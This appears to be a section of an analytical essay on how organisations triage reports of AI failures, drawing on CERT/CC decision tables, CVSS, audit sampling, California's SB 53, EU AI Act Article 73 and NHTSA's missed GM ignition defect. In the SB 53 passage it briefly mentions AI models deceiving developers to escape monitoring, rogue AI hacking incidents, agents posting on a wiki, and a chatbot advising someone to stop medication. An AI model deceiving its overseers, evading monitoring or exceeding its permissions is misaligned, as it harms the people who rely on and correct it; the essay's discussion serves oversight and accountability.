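CERT/CC says the signs can't be put on a common scale and added up. Likelihood ratios provide a common scale, but only if somebody has counted how often each sign appears in valid and invalid reports. Multiplying the ratios would also count some problems twice, since a report that leaves out the model version will usually be hard to reproduce. A team without those counts may do better to weigh the signs by judgement and write down the reason for its decision.

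Two of the warning signs work poorly for reports of AI failures. Analysts are wary of reports of serious flaws that were trivial to find, because established products have usually had their obvious bugs fixed. But an AI model may be only a week old and still have obvious bugs. Analysts are also wary of rambling stories, but someone whose relative stopped taking medication on a chatbot's advice will naturally write a story.

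The full decision table has 192 combinations of answers. For a report that is private and whose sender has contacted the supplier, 24 combinations of the last four answers remain:

| Outcome | If the report is credible | If it is not credible |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 13 | 2 |
| Track | 5 | 10 |
| Decline | 6 | 12 |

These figures count combinations, and some combinations are much more common than others. They also differ from CERT/CC's written explanation, which says that CERT/CC declines reports that aren't credible. In the full table, ten combinations with a non-credible report lead to "track" and eight lead to "coordinate". Those eight all involve multiple suppliers, a super-effective attack and a significant effect on safety. The ranking rule supports these exceptions, because enough possible harm can outweigh a low probability.

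Presuming that reports are credible creates less work for CERT/CC than it would for many other recipients, because CERT/CC can still decline credible reports for other reasons. Of the 96 combinations with a credible report, 72 lead to "decline". The curl project's volunteers could not limit their work this way in 2025, because only they could fix curl, and only one report in twenty was genuine.

### The "report confidence" metric in CVSS

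The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, once adjusted its scores for doubt through an optional metric called report confidence. In version 3.1, analysts multiplied the score by 1 for a confirmed flaw, 0.96 if the evidence was reasonable but incomplete, and 0.92 if the cause or even the existence of the flaw was uncertain.

A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0 therefore fell only to 8.3 when its existence was in doubt, and still ranked above a confirmed flaw scored 8.0. If the first flaw had a 10% chance of being real, an 8% deduction was far too small for deciding which to investigate first. CVSS points don't measure expected harm, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible conversion would make the deduction large enough.

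FIRST, the association of security response teams that maintains CVSS, removed the report confidence metric in version 4.0, released in November 2023. That was probably an improvement, because a combined score of 8.3 could describe either a doubtful but potentially very serious flaw that needs checking or a confirmed, slightly less serious one that needs fixing. An AI developer that uses CVSS for severity should use a separate field to record the probability that the report is valid.

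### Reading a random sample of closed reports

Whatever rule a company uses, it will close some reports without investigating them. As with reputation thresholds, it must investigate a random sample of those reports to learn how many were valid. If triagers instead pick the closed reports that look most promising, they will overestimate how many valid reports were closed.

Suppose a team closes 2,000 reports in a quarter and confirms 140 others as valid. It then draws 5% of the closed reports, or 100, and investigates them fully. Three are valid. Scaling up gives about 60 valid reports among the 2,000, so the team has missed an estimated 60 of 200 valid reports, or 30%. With only three cases, the range of uncertainty is wide:

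| | Low end of 95% interval | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid share of closed reports | 0.6% | 3% | 8.5% |
| Valid reports closed | 12 | 60 | 170 |
| Share of all valid reports missed | 8% | 30% | 55% |

One quarter's audit can't distinguish a good filter from a very bad one. If the next three audits give the same result, the team will have found 12 valid reports among 400, and the interval for the share of valid reports the filter misses will narrow to about 19% to 43%. Finding none in the first 100 wouldn't have shown that the filter was good either, because up to 3% of the closed reports, or 60, could still be valid.

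A flat 5% sample is a poor way to look for rare but serious failures. If 200 of the closed reports allege serious harm, the sample will contain only about ten. The team could instead read 50 of those 200 and 50 of the other 1,800. Each valid report found in the first sample then represents four in its group, and each one in the second represents 36. The audit takes the same time and reveals much more about which reports of serious harm were wrongly closed.

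The auditor shouldn't be the person who closed the report. Mixing in some accepted reports and hiding the original verdicts helps keep the auditor from assuming that every report is bad. Someone who only rereads the text will often repeat the first triager's mistake, so the audit should include log searches and replays. At an hour per report, the audit takes 100 hours a quarter. That is a lot of time to recover three reports, but it also gives the company its only estimate of how many valid reports it wrongly closes.

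### Appeals and second reviews

Appeals can find some of the same errors with less work, because the reporter points out what the triager missed. But they can't replace the random sample, since people tend to appeal when they have a strong case or know how the process works. If 30 of 100 appeals succeed, it doesn't follow that 30% of all closures were wrong. An ordinary user who filled in a web form may never hear that the company closed their report, and so may never appeal.

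Giving reporters a specific reason for closing their report makes appeals fairer. Someone who reads "we couldn't test this without the model version" can send the version, while "not applicable" leaves them guessing. Someone other than the person who closed the report should decide the appeal, and losing an appeal made in good faith shouldn't lower the reporter's score.

For reports in the highest severity band, a company could require two people to agree before closing one. If each would wrongly close 20% of valid reports and their mistakes are independent, together they would wrongly close only 4%. But the figure stays close to 20% if both misunderstand the product in the same way, so the second reviewer should have different expertise, or at least different information.

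### "Shall review" and "may review" in California

Some laws rank reports by source. Under California's SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services "shall review" critical safety incident reports from developers of the most advanced models and "may review" those from the public, according to the text in AGORA's archive. Developers must report these incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

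There is a reasonable case for requiring the office to review developers' reports while only permitting it to review the public's. Developers hold the logs and can investigate before they report, and the law forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Few companies are large enough to be covered, so the office can realistically read everything they send. Any member of the public can send a report, and if the office had to review every one, a few people with a language model could overwhelm it. Making these reviews optional also lets staff start with the best public reports.

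Developers have the strongest reasons to decide that an event doesn't qualify as a reportable incident, and public reporting is a check on them. Outsiders found the agents' posts on the German wiki before OpenAI acknowledged them. The California Assembly's committee analysis describes the purpose of incident reporting as tracking and addressing severe events in time, and an event's severity doesn't depend on who reports it. Under the law's wording, the office must read a developer's two-sentence notice but can ignore a hospital's report with full server logs.

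The office could avoid most of this problem without changing the law. It could give every public report a five-minute check, investigate those with evidence of serious harm, and audit a random 5% of the rest. If it received 1,000 public reports a year, the five-minute checks would take about 83 hours in total.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the reporting portal, where developers and the public can submit incidents confidentially. Large developers also use it to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. The law requires the incident form to ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Outsiders often won't be able to answer the last question. The form doesn't have to ask for the model version or a transcript, so staff may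 have to request the details needed to test the claim.

California's definition of a critical safety incident excludes most of the failures that users report, such as erased backups. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after a theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't occur in a test designed to elicit it. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law also didn't cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI. The governor then ordered agencies in September to develop stricter rules, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and in November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety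 framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists that day as the first due date. The summary only has to cover incidents the office has reviewed, so it may leave out public reports that nobody read. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't easily find out what the office passed over. Including the number of public reports received, reviewed and confirmed would solve this without identifying anyone.

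The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have followed California in passing laws on advanced models that include incident reporting.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident happened. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Companies must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

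Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments that took effect in late July postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main requirements for those systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for most uses listed in the act and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but its duties apply to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the classification rules apply. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

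The act also treats reports differently by source, though less sharply than SB 53. An authority that receives a company's notification under Article 73 has seven days to take appropriate measures. Under Article 85, anyone can complain to the authority about a breach of the act, and the authority must take complaints into account in its supervision. This duty is stronger than "may review", but it has no deadline and doesn't require the authority to investigate each complaint.

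### How NHTSA missed a deadly ignition switch

A duty to look at every report guarantees little if each one gets less than a minute. The US road-safety agency NHTSA screened every consumer complaint it received but still missed a defect in General Motors (GM) cars that investigators have linked to more than 110 deaths. The ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut down the engine and disabled the air bags. GM began recalling 8.7 million vehicles in February 2014.

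The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) screened complaints. The agency received nearly 78,000 in 2014, about 330 per working day. One employee read them all while spending roughly half of each day on other duties. If that left four hours for reading, each complaint got about 44 seconds. The employee set aside about 90%, and eight advanced screeners examined the rest.

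The complaints were often poor. The first screener estimated that 50% to 75% named the wrong part of the car and that a quarter lacked the detail needed to identify a safety problem. But some were excellent. In June 2005 a driver wrote to NHTSA that her Chevrolet Cobalt had shut off three times on the road, and that the dealer's service manager had reproduced the fault when his knee hit an object on her keychain. She had no reputation as a vehicle investigator, but her letter identified the part and supplied the equivalent of a successful replay of an AI failure.

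NHTSA also missed the defect when better-placed sources described it, so distrust of unknown reporters can't explain the whole failure. In 2007 GM sent NHTSA a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash, which identified the switch as a possible reason the air bags hadn't opened. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file, but neither recorded that link. Staff didn't properly understand when the air bags were supposed to open, so having a second person read the file did little to prevent the mistake.

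From 2013, when screeners had to start recording their reasons, until the recall, NHTSA received 926 complaints about the recalled cars. The first screener forwarded 27 of them, or 3%, compared with the usual 10%. Of those 27, 11 alleged that front air bags had failed to open, and the advanced screeners closed these 11 with notes such as "minimal hazard". An audit of a random 5% of the 899 complaints that were not forwarded would have covered about 45. It might have exposed the problem, but only if the auditors understood air bags better than the screeners did.

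In 2012 GM began sending NHTSA most of its documents in a newer Word format that the agency's analysis program couldn't read, and nobody noticed. Before the recall, staff reviewed only one of 13 GM field reports that may have concerned the ignition switch. A random check of unprocessed files would probably have found the problem within weeks.

NHTSA also chose its investigations largely by how likely they were to end in a recall, and about 70% of those it opened in 2011 and 2012 did. One division chief worried that repeatedly opening investigations without a recall would damage the agency's credibility with manufacturers. In 2013 NHTSA declined to investigate headlamp failures that had drawn about 400 complaints, partly because it doubted that a recall would follow. Under the ranking rule, a 70% recall rate would be a warning sign, because an agency that investigated unlikely but deadly defects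 would close more investigations without a recall.

In November 2007 a panel turned down a proposal to investigate the air bags, although it attributed four deaths to the problem. Nobody recorded the reason. NHTSA's head of enforcement wanted staff to learn more quickly, and the panel asked for someone to monitor the issue. The employee assigned to do so left in 2008, and nobody took over. Reopening a rejected proposal was also difficult. Four of the eight advanced screeners regarded "monitored" proposals as essentially denied, and one compared resubmitting them to "beating a dead horse".

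### What changed at NHTSA afterwards

NHTSA agreed to all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations and had completed 12 by November 2016, according to a letter from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016). By then, people could attach photographs and police reports to a complaint. Staff had six weeks to decide whether to open an investigation, and managers had to reassign a monitored issue when its screener left. The agency had also created tables that combined a defect's frequency with its severity, similar to severity bands. The recommendation for quality control of complaint screening was still open, although NHTSA had proposed suitable changes.

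People don't always follow written procedures. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Additional Efforts Are Needed To Ensure NHTSA’s Full Implementation* (2016) examined reforms that NHTSA had promised after a 2011 audit. By then NHTSA was recording its complaint reviews properly, but 18 of 43 files on possible defects contained no record of the work done before the file was opened.

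A later audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), suggests that the first filter had become much less strict. Of 75,267 complaints in 2019, 32,482 (43%) involved issues that needed further substantive review. The earlier 10% may not be quite comparable, but the increase is large. The bottleneck had moved to the later stages, with 26 of the 27 investigations in the audit's 2018 and 2019 sample missing the agency's time targets, although staff had grown from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021.

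The severity scores were also incomplete. In September 2021, 74 of the 182 issues under review (41%) had no priority score, including allegations of fires and fuel leaks. The auditors then followed ten issues with the highest scores. More than eight months later, NHTSA was still reviewing five of them and had not opened an investigation, even though three were rated red, the most serious level.

Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023) quotes the agency's deputy administrator, Sophie Shulman, as replying that NHTSA doesn't wait for an investigation to close before holding a manufacturer accountable. That fairly answers some of the criticism, because manufacturers often start a recall before NHTSA opens an investigation, and the agency oversaw 966 recalls in 2019. But it doesn't explain why fires and fuel leaks had no priority score,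 which staff needed to rank them against everything else in the queue.
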